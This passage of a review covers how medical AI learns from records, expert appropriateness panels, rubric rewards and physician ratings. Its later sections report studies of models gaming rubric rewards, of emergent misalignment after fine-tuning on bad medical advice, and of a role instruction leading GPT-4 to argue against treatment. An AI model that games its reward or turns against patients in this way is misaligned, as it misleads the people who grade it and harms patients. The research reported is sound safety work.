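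ClinSDT's results have a different weakness. Wu and colleagues trained the policy to choose doses that the forecasting model predicted would help, then used the updated forecaster to score the policy. If the forecaster overestimates a drug's benefit, the policy learns to give more of it and gets a better score for doing so. Each competing method also had its own forecaster, so the scores aren't on a common scale. ClinSDT also received a target based on how much each test patient's severity score had actually improved, which a doctor couldn't know in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their figures do not measure observed improvement in patients.

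A large test set and a common scoring method cannot remove confounding. If severity is missing from the 200-patient example, a test on another 200 such patients will again show 33% mortality with treatment and 18% without, and will wrongly support the harmful policy. Testing at other hospitals helps only if doctors there choose treatments differently or record more. The OVISS study's results from 227 outside hospitals therefore offer limited reassurance, since doctors in many of them may give vasopressin for similar unrecorded reasons.

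### Trials with patients

A trial that randomly assigns patients to a policy would avoid most of these problems. Kalimouttou and colleagues used existing records for OVISS, and they say that a randomised trial should come before use at the bedside. The review *Transforming sepsis management* mistakenly describes OVISS as a prospective study in real intensive care. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

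Existing trials give some support for starting vasopressin early, though not for the learned rule in particular. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reviews two of them, VASST and VANISH. In VASST, vasopressin seemed to improve survival among patients on lower doses of norepinephrine. In VANISH, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and fewer patients needed dialysis or similar kidney support. But Murray and colleagues cite pooled trial results in which vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by only about 5%, with a confidence interval that included the possibility of no benefit. The 19% lower odds in OVISS are surprisingly good by comparison, though odds and risks are not directly comparable and the pooled trials did not test the same timing.

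*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes a more direct test of timing. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate, in random order, between two thresholds for advising doctors to add vasopressin. The thresholds are doses of other vasopressors equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

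This trial could show whether starting earlier saves lives, but it doesn't use the OVISS rule. If the lower threshold works better, doctors could adopt it without any AI. To show that reinforcement learning adds something, researchers would have to compare the learned rule with a good fixed threshold. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

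Researchers have begun to test reinforcement learning on patients in other areas of medicine. Frost and Harris say such trials are scarce but cite a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of glucose control in type 2 diabetes and a 2026 pilot study on incontinence after prostate surgery. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite another trial, REINFORCE, which used reinforcement learning to personalise messages about taking medication. A badly chosen message does little harm, and the system can soon detect whether the patient took the drug. With vasopressors, a mistake can be fatal within hours, so researchers need much stronger evidence before they let a system learn from its own decisions.

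## Turning clinical standards and expert review into training signals

Old records often can't show whether a treatment helped, because sicker patients get different treatment. Doctors also judge care against standards, agreed in advance from trials and experience, for which patients should get which treatment. Developers can use these standards to label past decisions as sound or unsound, or to reward a system for following them.

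### How a panel rates a procedure

In the 1980s, RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a widely used method for setting such standards. Researchers using it ask a panel of experts to extend the evidence from trials to detailed scenarios that the trials didn't cover.

Fitch and colleagues set out the steps in their manual. Researchers first review the evidence on a procedure, such as surgery for narrowed heart arteries, then list scenarios that combine symptoms, medical history and test results. One scenario is a patient with severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, two narrowed arteries, a weakened heart, a very abnormal stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk. The lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to over 3,000 for cataract surgery.

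Each panellist rates the procedure in every scenario from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 means the harms and benefits are about equal or the panellist can't judge. Panellists give their first ratings alone at home. They then meet for a day or two, see each other's ratings, discuss their disagreements and rate everything again. Throughout, they imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital.

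RAND describes the method as a way of "reaching formal agreement" on how to interpret science, but the manual tells moderators not to force a consensus, because the aim is to find out where experts agree. If the experts had to agree, anyone who later used their ratings wouldn't see their doubts.

The label for each scenario depends on the median, which is the middle rating when they are in order, and on whether the panel disagreed:

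- **Appropriate:** a median of 7 to 9, without disagreement.
- **Uncertain:** a median of 4 to 6, or any median with disagreement.
- **Inappropriate:** a median of 1 to 3, without disagreement.

For a panel of nine, the usual definition of disagreement is at least three ratings from 1 to 3 and at least three from 7 to 9. Suppose one panel gives 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9. The median is 7 and no rating is below 4, so the label is "appropriate". Another panel gives 1, 2, 2, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9. The median is again 7, but three ratings are from 1 to 3 and five are from 7 to 9, so the label is "uncertain". A developer who stored only the medians would treat the two scenarios alike.

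A single rating can change the label. If one of the second panel's members had given a 4 instead of a 2, the label would be "appropriate". Researchers in Madrid developed a measure that depends less on these boundaries. It takes the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and finds disagreement if

gap > 2.35 + 1.5 · d

where d is the distance from the middle of the gap to 5. For the second panel, the gap is 4.4 and the limit is 2.95, so this measure also finds disagreement. It differs from the usual rule for a panel that gives 1, 2, 4, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9. The usual rule labels this scenario "appropriate", though four of the nine members gave a 4 or lower. The newer measure has a gap of 3.6 and a limit of 3.55, which makes the scenario "uncertain".

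To find underuse, panellists rate the scenarios judged appropriate a third time, now for whether the treatment is necessary. This stricter standard also requires a reasonable chance of a benefit that isn't small. A developer can use these ratings to mark a missing treatment as an error, which a label of "appropriate" alone would not justify.

### How far to trust a panel

Researchers can test a panel's reliability by having other panels rate the same scenarios. Fitch and colleagues cite a study that did this with three panels drawn at random from the same list of experts. Agreement was good for heart artery procedures but "less than adequate" for hysterectomy (removal of the womb), where trial evidence was much weaker. So panels seem less reliable where trial evidence is weaker, which is also where developers would most like an expert's opinion.

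A panel's membership also affects its ratings. Doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, doctors in related specialities rate it lower, and primary care doctors rate it lowest. The manual therefore recommends mixed panels. A system trained only on surgeons' ratings would probably recommend too much surgery.

Later trials have supported at least one panel's ratings. In 1984, when only one randomised trial existed, a panel rated surgery to clear the arteries in the neck. Six more trials appeared over the next 14 years. They confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios, which covered about 30% of the operations performed, and refuted none. The trials didn't test the ratings for the other 70% of operations.

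Long lists of ratings also contain mistakes. A Spanish panel on heart procedures met again to discuss 90 possible inconsistencies in its ratings of about 2,000 scenarios, such as a procedure rated appropriate after a normal stress test but not after an abnormal one. A developer can search for such contradictions automatically before using the ratings, but a doctor has to decide which are mistakes.

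### From a standard to a label on each decision

Once a panel has rated a scenario, a program can apply the label to any number of past patients, whereas reviewers who read charts have to judge each patient separately. The manual includes a flow chart for hysterectomy in women with unexplained bleeding before menopause. In simplified form, the program would work like this:

1. If nobody took a sample of the womb lining before the operation, label the operation "inappropriate".
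2. If the sample showed disease, use another set of rules.
3. If the sample was normal but the woman had not tried or adjusted hormone treatment, label the operation "inappropriate".
4. Otherwise, label her a "possible candidate", subject to any remaining checks.

Here "inappropriate" can mean that the operation came too early. The woman may still need it if hormone treatment fails, so a system has to learn the order of the steps rather than a general rule against hysterectomy.

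Rules for identifying low-value care usually exclude cases where the care might be justified. For example, the rule that Santiago and colleagues applied to antibiotics in New York excluded any visit with another diagnosis that might justify the drug. With more exclusions, a rule wrongly flags fewer good decisions but also misses more bad ones.

Cancer guidelines often come as decision trees, which are easier to turn into code. *MedGUIDE* uses 55 such trees, covering 17 types of cancer, to generate multiple-choice questions for language models. But a program can apply a tree to a real patient only if it has the facts needed at every branch. If another hospital sampled a patient's womb lining and her record doesn't show it, the program will wrongly label her hysterectomy inappropriate. The program needs a separate label for cases it can't judge, and researchers may have to ask patients for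 the missing facts.

Rules also go out of date. Fitch and colleagues warn against using criteria that assume doctors have stents to judge heart procedures done before stents were available. A developer should apply the rules of the time to judge doctors fairly, but use current rules to train a system for today's patients, so a prescription that was reasonable in 2015 may be a bad training example now.

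Patients with several diseases are harder to cover. Eleven yes-or-no facts about a patient make 2,048 combinations, and according to the manual, a panel would find more than 2,000 scenarios difficult to manage. Separate guidelines can also conflict. One may recommend an anti-inflammatory drug for arthritis while another advises against it in kidney disease. A program that applies both to a patient with the two diseases will label the same prescription sound and unsound. It would be safer to label such a case uncertain and leave the decision to a doctor.

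### Four ways to use the labels

In the earlier example of 100 bronchitis visits, doctors prescribed 70 antibiotics. A rule might label 42 of these prescriptions unsound and excuse the other 28 because of another diagnosis code, such as one for a sinus infection. If the model's inputs leave out these codes, it can't tell the patients apart.

The simplest use is to filter out the unsound examples. This leaves 28 prescriptions and 30 decisions not to prescribe, so the fitted probability of prescribing falls from 0.70 to 28/58, or 0.48. But filtering can't supply missing examples. If every doctor had prescribed and the rule had labelled every prescription unsound, filtering would remove every bronchitis visit, and the model would have to extrapolate from other illnesses.

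A developer can instead keep the unsound decisions as negative examples, and train the model to make them less likely. If a negative example counts as much as an ordinary one, training maximises

28 · log p + 30 · log(1 − p) + 42 · log(1 − p)

The best p is 28/100, or 0.28. Training on negative examples makes fuller use of the labels than filtering does, but a wrong label does more harm, because the model learns to avoid a good decision instead of just missing the chance to learn from it. Negative examples are also less informative when there are many choices. Marking one of 25 sepsis doses as wrong doesn't identify which of the other 24 was right.

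If a system learns from outcomes, the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system takes an action that the rule labels unsound. Suppose the system estimates, too optimistically, that an antibiotic is worth 2 points to a typical bronchitis patient and 8 points to one with severe lung disease. It gives the antibiotic to both patients if the penalty is 1, only to the second if it is 5, and to neither if it is 10. A penalty allows exceptions when the evidence for them is strong, but the developer has to choose its size, and the system's estimates may be wrong.

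The last option is to forbid the action. The program sets its probability to zero and rescales the others. If a model gives probabilities of 0.7 to an antibiotic, 0.2 to rest and 0.1 to an inhaler, forbidding the antibiotic changes them to 0, 0.67 and 0.33. This blocks the action however badly the model has learned, and developers can update the list of forbidden actions without retraining. But the ban applies whatever the evidence about the patient, even when it supports the action.

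An outright ban suits rules that have few exceptions and serious consequences when broken, such as not giving penicillin to a patient with a confirmed severe allergy. Negative examples or a penalty are better suited to antibiotic prescribing for bronchitis, because some patients with bronchitis need antibiotics. Filtering is reasonable when the records contain plenty of good decisions and the labels are accurate, but labels based on diagnosis codes can be inaccurate because doctors sometimes leave out a code.

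### Exceptions and uncertain cases

A program cannot distinguish between a doctor who rightly departs from a rule and one who ignores it. Fitch and colleagues would let doctors choose differently from the panel as long as they explain why. They suggest collecting the explanations on a central website, where reviewers could correct faulty reasoning and turn common exceptions into new options. A developer could likewise keep any decision with a recorded reason out of the training data until someone has reviewed it. The reasons need some checking because doctors may learn to enter whatever the program accepts.

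Software from Erasmus University in Rotterdam collected reasons in this way for decisions about treating an enlarged prostate. A urologist entered the patient's details and chose a treatment. The program then showed the panel's ratings, and the urologist could change the choice and record the reasons for it. For one patient, the program estimated a 96% chance that another panel would rate surgery appropriate and almost no chance that it would rate the drug finasteride appropriate. Developers could use such percentages to weight examples instead of sorting them into good and bad.

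Experts' disagreement is also worth keeping in the data. The medical imaging scale described in *appropriateness rating*, which is derived from the RAND method, has a category called "May be appropriate (with disagreement)" for cases in which most committee members' ratings differ from the median. A system could give a recommendation when the label is "appropriate" or "inappropriate" and refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors would then get the least help with the hardest patients, but a confident recommendation for those patients would misrepresent what experts know.

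### Rubrics for language models

A fixed list of scenarios works for a decision such as whether to operate, but not for a language model's answer to a patient's question, which can take too many forms to list. Developers instead use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models, has a well-known set. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations.

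*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion describes one thing to look for in an answer, such as accurate facts or advice to seek urgent care. It carries positive or negative points, and a human expert or another model marks whether the answer meets it. Because the criteria are separate, a developer can see why an answer lost points.

To train on a rubric, developers combine the marks into one reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula

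R = [Σ over w > 0 of w · g + Σ over w < 0 of |w| · (1 − g)] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's points and g is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. An answer therefore earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones.

Suppose a patient has had a cough for five days and asks whether to take some leftover antibiotics. A hypothetical rubric gives 5 points for explaining that antibiotics rarely help bronchitis, 3 for listing warning signs such as breathlessness, and −7 for recommending the leftover pills. Adding 7 to the total and dividing by 15 scales the score to between 0 and 1. An answer that gives the explanation but omits the warning signs scores (5 + 7)/15 = 0.80. An answer that includes both but also recommends the pills scores 8/15, or 0.53. A blank answer scores 7/15, or 0.47, because it avoids the bad advice.

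Many developers use a training method called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three answers then score about 1.39, −0.46 and −0.93, training makes the first more likely and the other two less likely.

Physicians can't easily write a rubric for every question. For *ClinAlign* (2026), GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics, and physicians selected, revised and extended them to produce 7,034 training examples. Training on these examples raised a small model's score on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, from 5.2% to 22.9%, slightly above GPT-5.1-Instant's 20.8%. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a way to save more of physicians' time by turning their criteria for particular questions into general ones that developers can reuse.

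Some researchers train on HealthBench itself. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 of the benchmark's conversations for training and the other 1,000 for evaluation. Both sets of rubrics come from the same physicians' project, so a higher score may partly mean that the model has learned what these rubrics tend to reward.

When physicians disagree about a criterion, developers can leave it out. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses a subset of HealthBench containing only criteria on which physicians strongly agreed, such as referring emergencies and avoiding unsafe advice. Clear criteria make the reward more consistent, because judges are less likely to score the same answer differently. But a model trained only on these criteria gets no guidance on questions that divide physicians.

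### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

A language model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, just as a doctor's bad decision can turn out well, so some researchers reward each step of the reasoning. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions while searching for evidence. They worked with clinicians to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, judging it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision.

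The initial list of 26 criteria was cut to 15. A program merged criteria that overlapped, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed those that models met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time. The last rule is risky in medicine. If models check for a drug allergy in 96% of cases, the rule would remove that criterion, though the other 4% could be the most dangerous cases. A medical expert reviewed the final list, which should catch some of these losses.

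During training, a language model scored each step against the criteria that applied to it. Zhang and colleagues compared that score with the scores of other steps taken in similar circumstances, and added a small multiple of the result to the reward for a correct final answer. The table shows average accuracy on seven medical question sets for two models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

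| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Search without reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| With a rubric score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| With a rubric score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Step rewards raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points compared with rewarding only the final answer. (The paper's introduction puts the gain at 10.8, but its results support 5.8.) A rubric score for the whole attempt barely helped, probably because it gave good and bad steps the same credit. The gain from step rewards was smaller, at 1.1 and 2.1 points, when the models had first learned from a stronger model's worked answers. Developers who already have good worked examples may therefore gain little from step rewards.

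For each exam question in *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a program retrieved relevant guidelines and medical literature, and a large language model used them to mark each step of an attempted answer right or wrong. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict these marks. The smaller model scores an attempt by its worst step, so several good steps can't make up for one serious error.

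A cheaper way to label a reasoning step is to have a model finish the answer from that step many times and count how often it succeeds. This outcome-based method can penalise sound reasoning that later goes wrong, much as people judge doctors by their patients' outcomes. In one case, a model correctly suspected thyroid disease but then gave the wrong cause for the patient's double vision. The outcome-based method marked the early steps as poor, while a medical expert and the document-based method marked them as correct. On hard questions, the document-based labels correlated at 0.71 with experts' marks, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for two versions of the outcome-based method. The comparison used only six questions, three of them hard.

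The reported gains of up to about 13 points come partly from voting across repeated answers and partly from the guideline checks. When a model answered each question from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 64 times, its average accuracy was 68.8%. Taking the most common answer raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by the step scores raised it to 78.2%. So most of this gain came from voting, and the guideline checks added about 3.4 points.

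Yun and colleagues also trained a model on only the attempts with the best scores. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 67.2%, slightly lower than the original model's. It did better than the original only when its answer was chosen by a vote among several attempts, and the gain was about one point when the vote used the step scores. In this experiment, checking the model's answers helped much more than filtering its training data.

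Exam questions have an agreed answer, which makes it easier to tell whether rewarding individual reasoning steps helps, but they may not test everything that matters with patients. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests models that score reasoning steps on 14 kinds of clinical reasoning error, including missed safety checks and failure to consider enough diagnoses. Tests from mathematics don't cover such errors.

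### Meeting the criteria without giving good care

A model may learn to earn points without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this by training a language model with medical rubrics and a judge model, then checking the judge's marks against those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the rewards rose sharply, but many were undeserved. All three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly earned points (weighted by value) early in training and 65% later. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

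Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, treated implied information as if it were stated, or accepted a related topic instead of the exact point. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the same problem: judges awarded points even after researchers removed the required information from an answer. Correcting one such mistake could change whether training made the answer more or less likely. Adding explicit checks for the required information improved results on medical tasks.

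A better judge can't correct a poor rubric. After training a model with the better judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three strong models compare its answers with the original model's. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when given the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when judging without it. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

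The rubrics may have encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was for things an answer should include. A model can earn most of those points by adding facts and warnings, even if some are wrong or irrelevant. The same pattern appeared with HealthBench, where the share is lower, at 76.1%. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and doctors might have rated the longer answers differently.

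Doctors' records have a similar problem. A clinician who orders every test is unlikely to miss one that a reviewer would look for, but patients may get tests they don't need. Rubric criteria that deduct points for unnecessary treatment would counter this. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding more negative criteria and updating rubrics during training as new faults appear, though they didn't test either. Nobody can list every way an answer might be wrong, so developers would still need doctors to read some answers without the rubric.

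## Language models trained on medical text and physician feedback

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, first on general text, then on example answers, and then on people's ratings of its answers. Some also train it on clinical notes. At each stage the model learns from different people, who may be wrong about different things.

### From web pages to clinical notes

In the first stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in websites, books and other writing. This is behaviour cloning, where the state is the words so far and the action is the next word. Weisenthal points out that the model's advice on statins will then depend on its training text. If most of the text about statins came from online discussions of side effects, the model's answers will focus on side effects. If most came from textbooks, the answers will explain how statins work, and if most came from guidelines,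 the answers will probably repeat the guidelines. None of these answers comes from weighing one patient's risks against what that patient cares about.

Clinical notes are closer to real decisions. A typical note records what the patient reports, what the examination and tests found, what the doctor thinks is wrong, and what the doctor plans to do. Developers can give the model everything up to the plan and train it to write the rest. For the 58-year-old smoker, the input would describe his smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the plan might tell him to start a statin. The model's probability for a whole plan is the product of its probabilities for each word:

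π(plan | findings) = π(word₁ | findings) · π(word₂ | findings, word₁) · …

Training maximises the logarithm of this product, which is a sum with one term for each word. The treatment decision may affect only a few of those terms. Suppose plans for patients like this man are 40 words long and differ only in whether one word is "start" or "defer". A model that predicts the other 39 words well and guesses that one will still write plans that read like a doctor's.

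Weisenthal calls this fluency a facade. If doctors mention trials in their notes, the model will learn to mention them too, though nothing in its training showed whether the patients who took the statin had fewer heart attacks. A reader can't tell from the wording whether the doctors it copied followed the evidence. Weisenthal worries that patients who would rightly question a risk calculator may be less sceptical of something called artificial intelligence, even though both can be biased or fail on unusual patients.

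Developers could add outcomes to the training data from later notes in the patient's record. Weisenthal suggests reading the notes from the ten years after a statin decision to find out whether the patient had a heart attack, what side effects they suffered and how they felt about both. Another language model might extract this information. Training could then reward plans that led to good results, with a penalty for straying too far from what doctors write. The model's reward would then depend on which of the two words it chose. However, later notes can be missing because patients move away or change doctors, and taking outcomes from notes doesn't remove confounding by indication.

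### Ratings by users and doctors

Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. They often start with example answers that people have written for the purpose. Physicians who write these answers can spend more time on them than on a note at the end of a shift, and developers can choose the physicians. But the model is still imitating, so a physician who wrongly believes that antibiotics help bronchitis will pass that belief on.

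After that, people rate the model's own answers, and training favours the kinds of answers they like. Weisenthal writes the goal as

maximise over π: E_π[S(A, Q)] − λ · d(π, π̂)

where Q is the question, A the answer, S the user's satisfaction with it, and π̂ the model that only imitates. The penalty λ · d keeps the answers close to ordinary human writing. This has the same form as the objective for learning treatments while staying close to clinicians, but satisfaction has replaced the patient's utility. If the people giving ratings prefer diet and exercise to drugs, the model will learn to recommend diet and exercise. Their preference doesn't change how likely a statin is to prevent a heart attack in the person asking.

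Developers can improve a chatbot's ratings more easily than its treatment advice because they can give different users different answers and see which ones people prefer. They learn quickly what pleases users, but learning what helps patients would take a trial or years of follow-up.

Using physicians' ratings avoids the problem of users preferring pleasant answers, but it can reinforce errors that physicians share. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 bronchitis visits ended in an antibiotic prescription. If physicians compare an answer recommending the antibiotic with one advising against it, and each prefers the answer that matches their own practice, they will choose the one recommending it in 70% of comparisons. The usual model of such comparisons then gives that answer a reward 0.85 higher than the other, the same difference that inverse reinforcement learning inferred from the prescriptions.

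If the distance d is the KL divergence of π from π̂, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π̂(a) · exp(r(a) / λ)

where r is the reward learned from the ratings. Imitation alone would recommend the antibiotic with a probability of 0.70. With λ = 1, training on the ratings raises this to 0.84, and with λ = 0.5 to 0.93. The physicians' opinion has counted twice, once in the examples and again in the ratings, and a minority who practise correctly have less influence than they had in the records. Rubrics avoid some of this if their criteria come from trials instead of from the raters' habits.

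### One boy, two recommendations

Isaac Kohane, who edits the journal *NEJM AI*, described a test of GPT-4 in a 2025 talk.

Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) describes how GPT-4 assessed the case of a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. When a researcher told it to respond as a paediatric endocrinologist, it recommended growth hormone. When told to respond as a health insurer's representative, it gave a scientific-sounding rationale for refusing the treatment.

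Imitation explains this fairly well. Specialists and insurers write differently about growth hormone, and GPT-4 had learned from both, so its assigned role determined which kind of text it continued. In the treatment problem, by contrast, the best choice for a patient does not depend on who asks. An insurer may reasonably count costs that an endocrinologist ignores, but the chance that the hormone helps the boy is the same for both.

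This is one case, retold from a talk, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how often newer models do the same. GPT-4 also did what the researcher asked. The danger is greater when the patient or doctor doesn't know which role the model has been given. An insurer or hospital can put such an instruction in software where nobody else can see it, and the answer will still read like neutral medical advice. Kohane estimates that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could redirect billions of dollars.

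Critics of medical AI have mostly worried about racist or sexist patterns in training data. Kohane argues that human feedback matters more, because it teaches a model whose perspective to put first. The two problems overlap, since the people who give feedback may share the prejudices of those who wrote the records.

In 2024 Kohane also tested how far models agree with his own judgement as a doctor. He took 200 pairs of simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should have priority, and gave the same choices to GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three often agreed with him on simple cases, but much less often when both patients had urgent needs. Gemini's choices were closest to his. Claude was the most consistent when he repeated a question, while GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself.

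The doctor then gave the models some of his own decisions as examples. GPT-4 became more consistent and agreed with him more, but Claude became less consistent and agreed with him less. So a few examples from an expert don't reliably make a model agree with that expert more. But the models were compared with only one doctor, so where they disagreed with him, he may have been wrong or the choice may have been hard.

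Kohane thinks developers should adjust models to local laws, norms and resources. His Human Values Project compares models' choices with those of communities in several countries. Training models to copy local doctors would be a poor way to make these adjustments, because the models would learn the doctors' mistakes along with the community's values.

### Fine-tuning on bad medical advice

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began to advocate harming people.

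Medical advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. An obviously wrong health answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

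The copies trained on wrong advice gave such answers, and those trained on correct advice didn't. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to notice subtle errors. However, 10 of the 44 questions were about health, so some of the harm measured in the copies trained on health advice was within medicine.

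Rewards can produce the effect too. Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that scored inaccurate answers higher, and the model became misaligned in many of the fields they tried. This is relevant to training on physicians' ratings, although real raters don't set out to reward mistakes.

According to the researchers, the spread happens because a model has learned from general text about characters who give bad advice and also do other bad things. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model imitate such characters more, including their other bad behaviour. To test this, the researchers looked for patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger after the fine-tuning. One was associated with toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned copies suppressed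 them.

Not every model reacts this way:

- *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in models with more than 200 billion parameters.
- *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat and found negligible misalignment in two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters.
- Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, used the same proportions on a model with 14 billion parameters, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to general questions were misaligned.

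Size alone can't explain these results, since Epifano's model has far fewer than 200 billion parameters. The base models, training settings and definitions of misalignment all differed. Developers therefore can't assume that using a small model or adding some chat data will prevent misalignment, and they have to test the model they train.

The harm also varies by subject. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The model trained on career advice generally gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, but it also gave some to questions about everyday relationships and its own worldview.

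### Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them

Epifano found that deleting bad examples from the training data helped surprisingly little. The data contained 6,849 bad medical answers and 6,849 ordinary chat examples. Epifano either deleted a random selection of the bad answers or had another language model replace them with correct answers to the same questions. The table shows what share of the trained model's coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

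| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference between correcting and deleting 10% of the bad answers could be due to chance. Correction clearly did better at 25% and 50%, and it also did better at 25% with a second model and with bad financial advice. Correction also improved the medical answers, and at 25% the model scored 12.9 points higher on new medical questions, on a 100-point scale, than it did with deletion.

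One likely reason is that deleting half the bad answers still leaves nearly all the medical answers bad, so the model has almost no good ones to imitate. Correcting half of them makes about half the medical answers good. Epifano's other tests fit this explanation. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them brought no clear benefit. Deleting a quarter of them and adding the same number of correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, between the results for deletion and correction.

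Developers can also correct a model that has already become misaligned. Wang and colleagues started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. In Epifano's experiments, a short round of training on corrected medical answers lowered the share of misaligned answers by 12.5 percentage points more than training on the same amount of ordinary chat.

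Another option is to stop training early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models learn the narrow task before the misalignment appears, so early stopping avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the task. But if the task is giving bad medical advice, the model still gives it. A developer who checks only for malicious answers could conclude that such a model is safe.

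### What this means for clinical records

These experiments used answers written to be wrong, while doctors' notes mix good and bad decisions, and most of the bad ones come from people trying to help. The results therefore don't show that training on ordinary clinical notes would make a model malicious. A note recording an unneeded antibiotic prescription probably doesn't resemble a villain's writing. The finding also concerns language models, whereas an order recommender such as ClinicNet has no characters to imitate and can only learn the bad orders themselves.

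Training data that is only partly wrong can still misalign a model. Wang and colleagues varied the share of subtly wrong health answers in a dataset of 6,000 and found mild misalignment at 25%. At 5%, the model gave no misaligned answers, but its internal pattern linked to toxic characters was already stronger, so developers might use that pattern as an early warning. The 25% isn't comparable with the 27.6% of emergency antibiotic prescriptions that looked unsound, because the prescription figure covers only one kind of decision.

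Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless datasets written by people. Deliberately wrong advice can't have caused this, so a developer who fine-tunes on clinical notes should run the same checks even after removing every bad decision.

Where doctors disagree, deleting unsound decisions from the records should work better than deletion did for Epifano, because the sound decisions remain. But if nearly all doctors make the same mistake, somebody has to supply the correct answers.

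Corrections are harder to write for a patient's record than for a made-up question. The right treatment may depend on something the doctor saw but didn't write down, and a language model that rewrites the plan has no access to it. Even on simple questions, 14 of Epifano's 1,712 corrections still scored as bad advice. The experiments also start with a known set of bad answers. Epifano tried to build a tool to find bad answers in the mixed data, but it failed on new examples.

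### When the trainers know less than the model

Correcting a model requires a teacher who knows the right answer. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked how to get the best health advice from a model that may have more medical knowledge than the people training it. Her example was GPT-3, which was trained on a vast amount of text about medicine but learned to continue text as some internet user might. It could perhaps have given better advice than many people on a web forum, but nothing in its training pushed it to do so.

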